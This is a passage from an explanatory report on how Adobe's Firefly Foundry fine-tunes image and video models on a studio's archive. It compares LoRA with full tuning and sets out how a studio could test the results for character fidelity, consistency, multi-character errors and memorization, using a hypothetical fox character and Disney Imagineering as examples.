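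#### What recent comparisons found

*LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 study by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compared LoRA with full tuning at ranks from 1 to 512. On small and medium-sized sets of examples, LoRA learned as well as full tuning, and each training step took slightly more than two-thirds as much computation. LoRA fell behind when there was more to learn than the added matrices could hold.

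LoRA also did worse when the researchers adapted only the model's attention layers, which pass information between different parts of the input. Rank 256 in those layers was less effective than rank 128 in the layers that process each part separately, even though both trained about the same number of parameters. The best learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step, was about ten times higher for LoRA than for full tuning. A studio comparing the two methods therefore needs the engineers to choose suitable settings for each, because LoRA can easily look bad with settings borrowed from full tuning.

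*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, by Reece Shuttleworth and colleagues (revised 2025), examines the weights of models tuned with each method. Models tuned with LoRA generally forgot less, but their weight matrices gained strong new patterns that full tuning didn't produce. Weakening those patterns restored some of what the models had forgotten. The patterns built up when the researchers trained a model on one task after another, which could matter to a studio that plans to add each new season of a series to the same model.

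In an earlier study closer to what Adobe describes, Dan Biderman and colleagues (2024) further trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on about 20 billion tokens (pieces of words) of programming code or mathematics. Full training taught the model more of the new subject than LoRA did, but also made it forget more of what it already knew. The changes full training made had 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA.

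All three studies used language models, so their numbers may not apply to image models. In *T-LoRA* (2025), Vera Soboleva and colleagues found that an image model tuned on a single picture overfits most at the noisiest steps, when it settles the general layout. This helps explain why a tuned model can reproduce a character's original background along with the character.

For a studio with one character and thirty drawings, LoRA is almost certainly enough. The case for full training is stronger with 200,000 pictures of a whole village, but a high-rank LoRA might still match it. At rank 256, LoRA would train about 2.1 million numbers for the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, or 12.5% as many as the original matrix contains. Adobe hasn't published a comparison, so a studio could ask for a LoRA trained on the same pictures as a baseline, which would cost a fraction of the full project.

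LoRA also helps a studio with complicated rights. Adobe could train a separate LoRA only on footage of one actor and keep that footage out of all other training. If the actor later withdrew consent, the studio could delete that LoRA without retraining the rest of the model.

### What deep tuning appears to mean

Elsakr told VentureBeat that Adobe is "surgically reopening" its Firefly models. Elsakr also spoke of "going back in time" and called the method "continuous pre-training", which researchers usually call "continued pretraining".

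"Going back in time" may mean that Adobe starts from a version of Firefly saved before the finishing stages. After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to make its pictures more attractive, improve safety or speed it up. If Adobe starts from a version saved before this work, it has to repeat the work for every customer. The advertisement for the senior manager fits this reading because it mentions both pre-training and post-training. In *Applied Scientist*, Adobe asks for experience of "mid-training", the stage in between, when developers use a smaller and more carefully chosen set of data. That term may best describe what Foundry does, though the advertisement is about Adobe's image and video models in general.

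Fast Company Middle East at one point makes the same mistake as The Verge, describing a model trained only on the client's data. But it also says that Adobe reopens Firefly and that the resulting model keeps the base model's knowledge of the world.

#### A worked example of overweighing

Elsakr said that in deep tuning "we overweigh the model to dial some things differently". SiliconANGLE took this to mean giving extra emphasis to a brand's distinctive features. The simplest way to do that is to train the model on each of the customer's pictures far more often than on other pictures.

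Suppose a studio supplies 200,000 images and Adobe adds them to 1 billion from the base model's training. The studio's images are 0.02% of the total. If Adobe picks 10 million training samples at random, only about 2,000 will come from the studio, and the model will not be trained on the other 99% of the studio's images.

If the engineers set the studio's share to 20%, or 1,000 times its natural level, the computer draws 2 million samples from the studio's 200,000 images. The model therefore sees each one about 10 times. The other 8 million samples come from the base images. Each base image has less than a 1% chance of being drawn, but that hardly matters because millions of them contain trees, rain or kitchens.

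| Studio's share of samples | Average views of each studio image | Samples from base images | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.01 | almost 10 million | The model learns almost nothing about the franchise |
| 5% | 2.5 | 9.5 million | It picks up the style and main characters but misses details |
| 20% | 10 | 8 million | It draws details more reliably and loses a little general ability |
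| 50% | 25 | 5 million | The franchise starts to appear in unrelated pictures, and copying becomes more likely |
| 100% | 50 | none | General ability fades quickly, and the risk of copying is highest |

The settings are invented, and the last column is only a rough expectation. A high learning rate could cause serious forgetting at a share of 20%, and a low one could keep the model from learning Tansy's scarf at a share of 50%.

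A longer run is gentler on the model's general abilities. If studio images make up 5% of 40 million samples, the model still trains on each one 10 times, but it also trains on 38 million base images instead of 8 million. This takes four times the computing, so a customer who wants both a faithful fox and a good general model may have to pay for the longer run.

The same arithmetic limits what engineers can do for minor characters. Suppose 120,000 of the studio's images show Tansy, 4,000 show the badger and 200 show the miller. If the model trains on each image 10 times, training includes 1.2 million views of Tansy, 40,000 of the badger and 2,000 of the miller. Engineers would have to use each picture of the miller 200 times to match the badger's total and 6,000 times to match Tansy's. With 6,000 repeats, the model would probably learn to reproduce those 200 pictures and little else about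 the miller.

It would be safer to have artists draw the miller another 300 times, in new poses and places. The studio could also generate pictures with an early version of the model, have artists choose the correct ones and add those to the training set. Adobe asks for experience with such synthetic data in its job advertisement for the data manager, but it doesn't say whether Foundry uses it for customers' characters. The artists might miss a small error, such as a sixth stripe on the scarf, and the next version of the model would then learn it from hundreds of pictures.

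#### Limiting what the model forgets

A model forgets because the same parameters serve many purposes. Changing them to improve how the model draws Tansy may also change how it draws a dog or a city street, and training won't detect this unless dogs and streets are in the training mix. Artists would notice that every heron looked like a resident of Tansy's village, or that the model could no longer make a realistic photograph.

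The most direct way to keep a model from forgetting its earlier training is to mix some of the old pictures in with the new ones. In a 2024 study of language models, Adam Ibrahim and colleagues mixed in old text and carefully scheduled the learning rate. They used 5% old text when the new text was similar to the old, and 25% when they moved the model from English to German. The resulting models performed about as well as models retrained from scratch on all the data, and training them took much less computation.

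Adobe has an advantage here because it holds Firefly's original training data. A studio that downloads an open-weights model usually gets the parameters without the training images. It can use DreamBooth's approach, which is to generate pictures of ordinary foxes with the original model and mix them into the training so that "fox" doesn't come to mean only Tansy. But generated pictures preserve the word's general meaning less well than the original photographs would.

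Adobe would lose that advantage if it built a customer's model on Google's technology and Google did not share its training data. A similar problem could arise with the NVIDIA models planned for Foundry. Adobe has said that the next Firefly models will also draw on Cosmos, NVIDIA's open models for simulating the physical world, but it has not said how NVIDIA's models and Firefly will be combined.

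Engineers can also lower the learning rate, stop training earlier, or average the tuned model's parameters with the base model's. Averaging needs no further training, so the studio can try several blends and choose one that still draws Tansy properly without drawing every heron as a villager.

Fast Company Middle East writes that Adobe's finished model is "overfitted" to the client's brand. Researchers consider an overfitted model a failure because it has learned its training examples so closely that it does badly on anything new. The reporter may have been thinking of Elsakr's word "overweigh". A studio wants a model that is trained heavily on Tansy but can still draw the fox in a pose no animator has tried.

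#### What Adobe hasn't published

Adobe hasn't said whether deep tuning changes all of Firefly's parameters or only some. It also hasn't said what share of the training data comes from the customer, how many times each picture is used in training, or how small an archive can be and still work. It hasn't said who writes the captions, or whether it removes near-duplicates and keeps a held-out set. Adobe gives no settings or measurements for its repeated rounds of review and tuning.

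Some of these details could help a competitor, so Adobe has a reason not to publish them, but it has much less reason to withhold them from a customer who has signed a confidentiality agreement. At a minimum, the studio should get a record of the base version, the files and captions used, the mixing share, the number of training samples and the loss on the held-out set. Without that record, nobody will be able to tell whether a disappointing model needs better captions, more pictures or a longer run.

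### Whether more data makes the model bigger

A model's design fixes the number of parameters, and training changes their values. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 numbers whether the model learns from ten pictures or a billion. VentureBeat's statement that data added by companies often "expands the parameters of Firefly" is therefore wrong if taken literally. The wording is the reporter's summary, not a direct quotation from Elsakr.

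Engineers can make a model bigger by adding parts. One more layer of a common design, 4,096 units wide, would add about 200 million parameters. A LoRA adds 131,072 parameters for each matrix of the size described earlier, but engineers can merge it into the original matrix afterward, which returns the model to its original number of parameters.

They can also attach a network that lets the model follow a sketch or a pose. ControlNet, a well-known method from 2023, does this by copying part of the image model and training the copy. In its job advertisement *Staff AI VFX Engineer* (2026), Adobe asks for working knowledge of both LoRA and ControlNet-style methods, so Foundry's engineers evidently work with such additions. Elsakr may have been describing an addition of this kind, or may have meant that the model's knowledge expands.

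A larger model could cost the studio more, because it usually needs more memory and time for each picture and Adobe charges for Foundry by usage. If Adobe proposes one, the studio should ask what the added parts do.

### One omni-model or several models

When Adobe introduced the term "omni-models" in January 2026, it did not say whether a customer gets one model or several. The term suggests a single model, as with OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024, where the "o" stood for "omni" and one network handled text, images and sound.

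Adobe's recruiters describe Foundry differently. According to the job advertisement *Staff AI VFX Engineer*, posted in May 2026, Foundry "doesn't ship a single model", and customers instead get a coordinated set of image, video, animation and 3D models. The advertisement doesn't mention audio or vector models as part of the set.

"Omni-model" is best understood as a name for a set of models. For Disney's theme-park designers, Adobe (2026) listed a sketch-to-image model, a custom image model and a 3D modeling capability, and Axios' *Disney puts Adobe's AI to work in its parks* (2026) also described them as separate tools. When Adobe and Disney announced their wider alliance in November, Adobe (2026) again wrote of "models" in the plural and said that the first film projects would focus on custom models for post-production and visual effects.

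An artist may therefore find that the image model and the video model render Tansy slightly differently. According to Adobe's advertisement, the new engineer will design the software that keeps a character's identity intact as it passes from one model to the next. The advertisement also lists consistency across a sequence of shots among the problems that "block adoption", and says that custom-trained AI for visual effects "doesn't have a playbook yet". Its tone is much more cautious than that of Adobe's January promises about fixing final frames.

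#### Why each medium needs its own material

A video model has to learn movement, and a film contains far fewer examples of movement than frames. At 24 frames per second, a 90-minute film has 129,600 frames, but only about 1,350 shots if the average shot lasts four seconds. Tansy, the main character, might run in only 20 of those shots, and in some of them the legs will be hidden.

The engineers need to cut the film into separate shots, or the model may learn that a scene can suddenly change to a different place. The captions must describe what happens over time, such as "Tansy runs left, slips and looks back". Animators often hold each drawing for two frames, so there may be only 12 new drawings per second. If the training clips mix this style with smoother computer animation, each caption should identify the style of its clip.

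The best sources for sound are the separate recordings of dialogue, music and effects made before the final mix. A model can't easily learn a sound such as the creak of a mill wheel if someone is always talking over it. Each voice needs a speaker's name and a transcript, and each effect needs a description.

A sketch-to-image model needs pairs of pictures, each made up of a rough sketch and a finished painting of the same subject. An old studio probably has thousands of both, but may never have recorded which sketch led to which painting. A program can make artificial sketches by tracing the outlines of finished paintings. But these are much tidier than what a designer draws in a meeting, so a model trained only on them may do poorly on real sketches.

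3D models are even scarcer. A studio could have 120,000 pictures of Tansy but only one approved 3D file, or no 3D file if the films were hand-drawn. The tool for Disney's designers turns 2D artwork into 3D prototypes, so it must fill in the sides that the artwork doesn't show. Most of that ability has to come from the base model, and the studio's files can only correct the result.

Hand-drawn characters can also change in ways that no rigid 3D shape can. Mickey Mouse's ears traditionally look like two circles from almost any angle, so they seem to slide around his head as he turns. Adobe names Mickey & Friends among the franchises for Disney's image model, and a sculptor working from that model's pictures would have to decide where to attach the ears.

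## Testing the model before artists rely on it

During the repeated rounds of review and tuning, Adobe and the customer judge a Foundry model's output on overall quality, fit with the brand and readiness for real creative work. Adobe hasn't said how many pictures they look at or what result counts as a pass. It hasn't published scores for a finished model, and no outside test of one appears to be public. In June 2026, Adobe wrote that the output of Disney's models stays true to the look of franchises such as *Frozen* and *Cars*, but gave no figures. In its November press release, Adobe promised Disney "production-ready outputs" and said that Imagineering was already using Foundry. In a blog post the same day, Adobe said more modestly that Disney's Imagineers were "experimenting with" it.

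A studio that wants figures will have to produce its own, which costs little compared with the model. An artist who spends 30 seconds on each picture can judge 2,000 of them in about 17 hours.

### Setting up a fair comparison

Testers should compare the Foundry model with the best cheaper method, such as reference images, a Custom Model or a LoRA trained on the same pictures. Each method gets the same requests and number of attempts, and the testers count every result, including the poor ones. Someone not involved in the test then removes the file names and shuffles the pictures so the raters don't know which method made each one.

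The best raters are the artists who draw the franchise. In *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026) compared several ways of keeping a real person recognizable. Their blind comparisons used only raters who knew the person, because a stranger may miss a small change that a friend would notice. Similarly, an animator who has drawn Tansy the fox for three years will notice a muzzle that is slightly too long.

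Mixing unlabeled official drawings in with the model's pictures helps show how strict the artists are. If they reject 5 of 50 official drawings, their standard is stricter than the franchise's own, and a pass rate of 90% is about as good as any model can get. Two artists should also judge some of the same pictures independently. If they often disagree, the studio needs a clearer checklist before it can attribute a low pass rate to the model.

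The studio should not show Adobe's engineers its final set of test prompts. If the team reviews the same prompts in every tuning cycle, the model may improve on those prompts but little on others.

| Test | What to generate | Main measure | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved design | 300 pictures of Tansy from all angles and at all sizes | Artists pass or fail each picture against a checklist | The notch is in the wrong ear, or the scarf has six stripes |
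| Consistency across shots | 50 sequences of six shots | Artists pass or fail the whole sequence | The scarf changes shade when Tansy returns |
| Two characters | 100 pictures of Tansy with the badger | Similarity of each animal to both designs, then an artist's check | The badger wears the scarf |
| Obedience to the prompt | 100 requests from a real production | Yes-or-no questions about each request | Tansy stands when the prompt says she is asleep |
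| New poses and places | 100 combinations absent from the training material | Pass rate compared with familiar scenes | A mill wheel turns on the moon |
| General ability | 200 prompts unrelated to the franchise | Blind choice between the tuned and base models | Every city street looks like Tansy's village |
| Close copies | 3,000 pictures, some made with captions from the training material | Search for the nearest training picture | The "new" painting is an old one with a different sky |

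### How many pictures are enough

Suppose artists find that 95% of the model's pictures are on-model. The chance of getting 20 on-model pictures in a row is then 0.95 to the 20th power, or 36%. For that chance to reach 90%, about 99.5% of the pictures would have to be on-model.

How much this matters depends on how the studio uses the pictures. If an artist checks each picture and generates a replacement for every bad one, getting 20 good pictures takes about 21 attempts, which is little extra work. But if the studio sends pictures straight to a theme-park app, or needs 20 shots to work together as a scene, most batches of 20 will contain at least one mistake.

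The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent, and they usually aren't. The model might draw Tansy correctly from the front every time and get half the rear views wrong. The studio should therefore report the pass rate for each angle, size and costume as well as the average.

A perfect score can mislead too. A model that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. After 300 clean trials, the studio can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 1%. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of trials:

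| Trials with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

These limits apply only to pictures like those tested. If the studio finds no faults in 300 portraits, it learns almost nothing from them about how well the model will draw a chase through a wood.

#### What 60 wins in 100 comparisons means

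Suppose the artists compare 100 pairs of pictures, one from the Foundry model and one from a LoRA, and prefer the Foundry picture 60 times. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would still win at least 60 comparisons about 6% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for Foundry's true win rate runs from roughly 50% to 70%, so its advantage could be anything from negligible to large. With 600 wins in 1,000 comparisons, the interval would narrow to between 57% and 63%.

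A studio can also overestimate its evidence by counting pictures. Three artists judging the same 100 pairs give 300 judgments, but these aren't independent because the artists all saw the same pictures. If all 100 pairs come from five prompts, the studio has learned mostly about those five prompts.

Even a decisive win rate doesn't show that either model is good enough. Artists might prefer Foundry's picture in 60 of 100 comparisons but accept only 33 of its 100 pictures for production, compared with 30 of the LoRA's. The cost of a usable image would then barely differ between the models. The studio needs to ask artists both which picture is better and whether each one is usable.

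### Fidelity to the approved design

A program can compare a new picture of Tansy with the approved design by turning both into lists of numbers, much as engineers do when they look for duplicates. It then usually calculates the cosine similarity:

**similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)**

Here *a* and *b* are the two lists. The top of the fraction multiplies them number by number and adds the results, and the bottom is the product of their lengths as vectors. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 24 and the bottom is 5 times 5, so the similarity is 0.96. Identical lists score 1. Real lists have hundreds of numbers, which come from a network such as CLIP or DINO that has learned to describe pictures.

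The score is useful for sorting thousands of pictures quickly, but it can miss the details a character designer cares about. If the model draws the notch in the wrong ear but gets the rest of the fox right, the score may hardly change. Face-recognition scores are more sensitive to small differences, but they come from models trained on human faces, so they are little use on a fox. A better test is a checklist based on the approved design, which would include the notch in the left ear, the five stripes, the correct green and the correct ratio of head to body.

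The checklist should cover portraits as well as difficult cases that come up often in artists' work, such as characters far from the camera and repeated edits. Ren and colleagues found that the face-similarity score of GPT-Image-2, a general OpenAI model working from reference pictures, fell from about 0.71 for large faces to 0.56 for faces less than a tenth of the picture's height. Its score also fell from about 0.71 to 0.53 over four further rounds of edits to the same picture.

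The same researchers trained separate LoRAs for their subjects on several open-weights models. The LoRAs often improved the likeness but sometimes made the picture look worse. The researchers work at Phota Labs, which sells the method that came out best, so someone else needs to confirm their ranking. The drop in quality is still worth checking for, because a studio that measures only likeness could easily miss it.

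#### How close general models come to "pixel-perfect"

In October 2025 Adobe said Foundry could help teams generate "pixel-perfect" outputs. This claim is hard to test literally, because a new picture has no original to match pixel by pixel. If the phrase means getting a character's details right, the general video models tested so far fall well short.

*AnimationBench* (2026) tests models that animate a starting picture, using 40 cartoon characters. Thirty were designed for the test, so the models could not have learned them as famous characters. An AI judge answers yes-or-no questions about each video, such as whether the character has a large round head with a dorsal fin. The eight models in the results scored between 33.85 and 75.83 out of 100 for appearance. Most struggled to keep a character consistent as it turned in a full circle, and some couldn't produce the turn at all.

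The test's designers also asked people to choose between pairs of videos from four of the models, and reported that their preferences matched the automatic scores. Nobody had tuned the models on the characters, so a Foundry model trained on thousands of pictures of Tansy ought to do better. A studio can check by running the same full turn on its own characters.

### Consistency across shots

On its June 2026 product page, Adobe says that Foundry's outputs remain "consistent and faithful across all formats and scenes". A model can be consistent without being faithful, for example if it puts a character's notch in the wrong ear in every shot.

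Automatic consistency scores can also be high when a model varies its images too little. *Story2Board* (2025) reports that the image model Flux scored unusually high because it drew similar characters with little change in pose or appearance, though it often failed to follow the story. *Audit & Repair* (2025) reports that similar backgrounds can raise the score even when the character changes, so its researchers cut out the characters and compared them without the scenery. A studio can do the same, and should compare each cutout with the approved design as well as with the other shots.

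*EntityBench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 140 episodes with 2,491 shots. Some episodes have 50 shots, and a character may be absent for dozens of them before returning. With existing systems, characters were less consistent after longer absences. This suggests that a studio could test its model on sequences in which Tansy leaves for several shots and comes back in different light.

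A study by He and colleagues found that two kinds of measure can rank systems differently. A system called StoryMem scored 0.792 for the visual similarity of characters, against 0.737 for the researchers' own system. When an AI judge decided whether the character was recognizably the same, the researchers' system scored 0.406 and StoryMem 0.226. The size of that lead may depend on the scoring method, because the two systems were about level on this kind of measure in a paired comparison of episodes. Either way, a studio shouldn't choose which model to buy based on one similarity score.

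Newer video models are better at following a sequence of shots but still have trouble with faces. In *MSBench*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 systems written scripts and scored 3,950 videos. On the main set of scripts, scores for keeping a face the same across shots ranged from 40.5 to 78.3 out of 100. The systems did better on clothing, shape and color, where 13 of the 14 scored above 80.

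Wan2.2, an older model, had the second-highest face score, 74.5, but the researchers could score only 32.1% of its relevant videos, often because there was no cut to a second shot. For Seedance 2.0, the leader, they could score 93.8%. A studio should count missing shots as failures and report them separately, because a model can otherwise look consistent when few of its videos could be scored.

The systems in MSBench worked from text alone, without reference pictures or tuning, so their scores don't predict Foundry's, but the test method is easier to reuse. *GroundShot* (2026) is a good source of difficult cases, with scripts that vary the camera angle and lighting, partly hide a character, return to an earlier place, or put two similar-looking characters in the same story.

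Artists still have to check the results. *Improving Character Identity Consistency in Diffusion-Based Visual Story Generation through Identity Memory* (2026) includes a story about a cartoon fox called Tomi, whose proportions and drawing style vary from frame to frame in one version. The researchers also use automatic scores, but they describe looking at the pictures as essential.

### Two characters in one frame

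When a picture contains two characters, the model can draw each of them badly or mix them up. Tian, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBind*, give the main mistakes useful names:

- **Drift:** Tansy no longer looks like Tansy, but doesn't look like the badger either.
- **Swap:** the fox has the badger's coat and the badger has the fox's scarf.
- **Dominance:** both animals look like Tansy.
- **Blending:** one animal has features of both.

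Tian and colleagues used six general image models to recreate 508 real photographs of two to four people from reference pictures and long written instructions. Google's Nano Banana Pro was the best at faces, getting 84.0% of them right without confusing them with another person's, but 25.3% of its images contained blended faces. It scored 95.4% on people's general appearance.

If each face had an independent 84% chance of being right, both faces would be right in about 71% of two-person pictures, and all four in about 50% of four-person pictures. Mistakes often occur together, so the real figures would differ, but a picture with more faces would still be less likely to have them all right. A studio that plans crowd scenes should therefore include them in its tests.

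Similar characters need a more careful measure because they are supposed to resemble each other. Tian and colleagues subtract the similarity the real people already had. Suppose the approved designs of Tansy and her brother have a similarity of 0.60. If a generated Tansy scores 0.62 against her brother's design, the difference is 0.02 and the model has probably made no error. If she scores 0.78, the difference is 0.18 and she has picked up some of his features.

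The score isn't reliable in every case. *MultiBinder* (2026) explains that common measures assume each generated face matches one reference, which a blended face doesn't. *MultiCompose* (2026) also counts two other kinds of error: an attribute that appears on the wrong character, and one that changes into something similar, such as a coat into a jacket. A character may also be missing from a crowded picture. Human raters for *MIBE* (2026) found that models sometimes gave the missing person's clothes or face to somebody else. The raters also found crowded pictures harder to judge, so the artists will need more time for them.

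#### Combining separately tuned characters

A studio that trains one LoRA for Tansy and another for the badger has to make them work together. Ren and colleagues found that likeness fell as they added more people to a picture, especially sharply when they stacked LoRAs.

*MORE* (2026) describes a way to combine LoRAs without more training and tests it on 20 prompts for each layout. The method lost a subject or produced a collage 3 times when one subject was above the other and 12 times when one was big and the other small. With three subjects, it failed 6 times. With only 20 prompts, 3 failures are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

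Training one Foundry model on both characters should help if the archive has plenty of pictures of Tansy and the badger together. This may be one of Foundry's advantages over separate Custom Models. The effect is easy to test, and Adobe could publish the result without revealing anything about how it trains its models.

### Prompts, poses and places

To test whether the model follows a request, someone turns the request into a few yes-or-no questions. For "Tansy asleep in a rowing boat at night, seen from above", the questions would be whether Tansy is there, whether her eyes are closed, whether she is in a rowing boat, whether it is night and whether the camera is above her. An AI model can answer most of these, with an artist checking a sample. It may still miss errors such as a scarf on the wrong side or a sleeping pose that makes Tansy look dead.

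Camera instructions deserve their own score, because a director would notice a wrong transition long before a small error in a costume. In MSBench, the best system scored only 58.1 out of 100 for following the requested angle, framing and movement. Some systems produced the right number of shots more than 95% of the time but turned more than 90% of the requested gradual transitions into hard cuts.

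The studio should count a picture as a success only if it both follows the prompt and looks like the character. When asked for Tansy the fox asleep, a heavily tuned model can draw Tansy perfectly but always standing, while a lightly tuned one may draw a sleeping fox that doesn't look like Tansy.

To test the model on new poses and places, the artists can compare its pass rate on familiar scenes with its pass rate on combinations that the engineers set aside before training. Suppose 90 of 100 familiar pictures pass but only 60 of 100 new ones do. The gap is 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19 to 41 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The engineers may need more varied pictures, better captions or a shorter training run.

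#### Testing "complete understanding"

Adobe (2026) claimed in January that Foundry models have a "complete understanding" of a franchise. That would include how Tansy runs, what frightens her and which door of the mill she would use. A few wrong answers are enough to show that a model's understanding is incomplete, but no test can prove that it covers everything about a fictional world.

AnimationBench includes questions about behavior and personality, such as whether a character uses its usual weapon or has the right kind of expression. The highest scores were 84.72 for behavior and 91.61 for personality, both well above the best score for appearance. But Framepack, which had the worst appearance score, still got 88.33 for personality, so a question such as whether a character looks cheerful is probably too easy to separate a good performance from a generic one.

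The studio's writers and animators can set harder tests. They might ask the model to show Tansy meeting someone she distrusts, without mentioning her expression, and see whether the artists recognize her reaction. A failure would show that the model has learned what the character looks like but still needs someone to direct her performance. The model could still be useful, because an artist could describe the reaction in the prompt.

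### General ability compared with the base model

Tuning can damage skills the model already had, so the studio should run 200 ordinary prompts through both the tuned model and the base Firefly model. The prompts might describe dogs, office buildings, rain on a window, a crowded train and a realistic photograph of soup. Artists should then choose the better picture in each pair without knowing which model made it.

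An even result doesn't rule out a modest loss of ability. If the tuned model wins 50 of 100 comparisons with the base model, its true win rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 60%. The tuned model could also match the base model on average but be much worse at one kind of image. For example, it might draw better landscapes but have lost the ability to make a photograph.

Some losses don't matter if a studio uses the tuned model only for Tansy, because it can keep the base model for everything else. The test matters more if artists want to combine Tansy with other subjects in one picture, such as a realistic modern airport.

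### Close copies of training pictures

A model has memorized a picture if it can produce a close enough match to count as a copy. A studio has three good reasons to look for copies of its own artwork, even though it holds the rights to that artwork.

The most serious risk is a leak. Suppose the archive includes the villain of a film due in two years. A freelancer making social media posts may have access to the model but not the archive, and an innocent request for "a rival for Tansy" could produce the villain's finished design. The studio can reduce this risk by leaving work out of the training material until it has been released.

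Memorization also makes the model less useful, because the studio is paying for new pictures. An artist who asks for ten ideas for a harvest festival doesn't want variations on one from an earlier film.

Third, someone may have included another person's work in the training data by mistake. If a freelancer kept the copyright in one painting, a close copy of it is much stronger evidence of a problem than a picture in a similar style, and it gives the freelancer something specific to show a court.

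#### How to search for copies

A program compares each generated picture with every picture in the training set and reports the closest match, or nearest neighbor. Researchers often measure similarity with SSCD, a score from a network trained to recognize copies even if they have been cropped or altered. An artist then looks at the closest pairs. The test prompts should include some captions copied word for word from the training set, because these are the most likely to reproduce their original pictures.

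An on-model picture of Tansy is supposed to resemble older ones, so the studio needs to know how much resemblance is normal. Official drawings that the engineers kept out of training provide a good baseline. If 1 in 100 of those drawings scores above 0.85 for similarity to its nearest training picture, but 8 in 100 generated pictures do, the model is probably copying.

A search of the studio's archive can miss a copied detail inside a new picture, such as a painted sign on a mill. It helps to cut pictures into smaller pieces and search for those as well, though this takes more computing. The search also can't find copies of pictures from Firefly's original training data, which only Adobe can search.

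If a test of 3,000 pictures finds no copies, the true rate of copying could still be as high as about 0.1%. If artists then made 100,000 similar pictures, as many as 100 could be copies. For unreleased designs, keeping the files out of training is much safer than relying on a test that found no copies.

#### What research on tuned models has found

Much of the evidence on memorization after tuning comes from small models or unusual pictures. *Revealing Subtle Phenotypes in Small Microscopy Datasets Using Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) compared four ways of tuning an image model on microscope pictures, including full tuning and LoRA. With only 10 training pictures, all four methods tended to memorize. Full tuning still struggled to produce genuinely new pictures when given more training pictures.

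The researchers also trained pairs of models on separate sets of pictures, then generated images from both using the same starting noise. The images should be similar if both models have learned the general subject, but should differ if each is copying its own set. A studio could try this cheaply with two LoRAs, each trained on a different half of its pictures of Tansy, before paying Adobe for a full run.

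LoRA seems less prone to copying under normal conditions. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes memorization in ordinary LoRA training as "relatively weak", and the researchers had to repeat selected pictures many times in the training set to study it reliably. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, found that LoRA also memorized much less than full tuning in language models. Repetition had less influence on memorization with LoRA than with full tuning in that study, so the two papers don't fully agree on what causes memorization, perhaps because text and pictures behave differently.

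The reassuring results for LoRA may not apply to Foundry. Elsakr told VentureBeat that deep tuning goes further than fine-tuning, and Adobe appears to give the customer's pictures extra weight. Both could increase copying, but a large, varied archive mixed with Firefly's original training pictures should reduce it. Without a test, nobody can say which effect is stronger.

The studio can use the repeated-picture method to test whether the model copies its training pictures. Before training, the studio's artists paint 20 harmless but distinctive pictures, such as Tansy juggling blue teapots on a glacier, and add them to the archive. Adobe's engineers use ten of them as often as an ordinary picture and the other ten as often as pictures of the rarest characters, which they repeat the most. After training, someone enters all 20 captions and compares the results with the originals. If the model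 reproduces the heavily repeated pictures, with details such as the teapots in the same positions, the studio's pictures of its rarest characters are also at risk of being copied, and the studio has learned this without using an unreleased character in the test.

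## Using the model from concept art to post-production

Disney's theme-park designers are the best-documented users of Foundry, although nearly all the documentation comes from Disney and Adobe. Kyle Laughlin, who runs research and development at Walt Disney Imagineering, said on Disney's website that Imagineering wanted to speed up its design process and that Adobe had approached it about becoming one of Foundry's first clients.

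On 16 June 2026 Adobe announced three workflows for the Imagineers:

- **Sketch to concept art.** A model turns a rough hand drawing into a fully rendered 2D picture, so a designer can compare dozens of directions.
- **Franchise images.** A custom image model generates material for Mickey & Friends, *Frozen*, *Moana*, *Lilo & Stitch* and *Cars*.
- **3D prototypes.** A third tool turns 2D art into 3D models that help designers plan a build, estimate materials and work with engineers.

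Adobe said in that announcement that Imagineers "will soon" use the models, but they had already begun trying them. Theme Park Insider's *Here is how Disney is using AI in theme park design* (2026) describes Imagineers using the system at their headquarters in Glendale, California, several weeks before the announcement. They started it by calling for "Jarvis", the name of the AI assistant in Marvel's *Iron Man* films. When a designer gets a wrong result, they tell the model so and try again.

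This seems to be the only outside eyewitness account. It describes Imagineers using the system to generate pictures and to find and assemble characters and environments from Disney's digital library. Some of the time saved may therefore come from better search, which a studio could get by organizing its archive, without retraining a model.

### One ride, from sketch to prototype

Adobe's demo video showed themed teacup ride vehicles becoming concept art and 3D models, according to Laughing Place's *Imagineering Partnering with Adobe Firefly Foundry for AI-Powered Theme Park Design Tools*. Suppose the studio that owns Tansy the fox wants a boat ride through her village and has the same three tools.

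A designer sketches a six-seat rowing boat passing the mill wheel, with Tansy waving from the bank. The sketch-to-image model generates 40 versions. One has a seventh seat, and several put the wheel where it would hit the passengers, so the designer throws these out. The prettiest of the rest is set at dusk, but the ride will be outdoors and most visitors will see it at noon, so the designer picks a daylight version. The designer then redraws the bow because the model has made the boat look like a gondola.

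The franchise image model then adds details such as a carved prow, the miller's shop sign and a row of herons on the roof. An artist who knows the characters checks the notch in Tansy's ear and makes sure her scarf has five stripes. The creative director approves one picture before anyone starts on the 3D version, because a sixth stripe is easier and cheaper to remove from a picture than from a fiberglass statue.

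The third tool turns the approved picture into a 3D boat. A model maker corrects the parts that the picture didn't show, and an engineer sets the real dimensions. If the prototype is 5% too big in every direction, it has about 10% more surface to paint and 16% more volume, so material estimates based on it will be wrong by about as much.

In its announcement, Adobe described Foundry as speeding up the whole process through to "construction-quality CAD models", the exact digital drawings that builders work from. But the three workflows stop at the prototype. Someone still has to decide how to bolt down the seats and how passengers get out if the boat stops under the wheel, and a qualified engineer has to sign off on both.

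Adobe says in a post about the project that Imagineers still scrutinize every color palette, environmental detail and character interaction. Neither company has described who approves what at Disney, so the checks in this example are only a sensible arrangement that a studio could copy.

### Where "months to days" comes from

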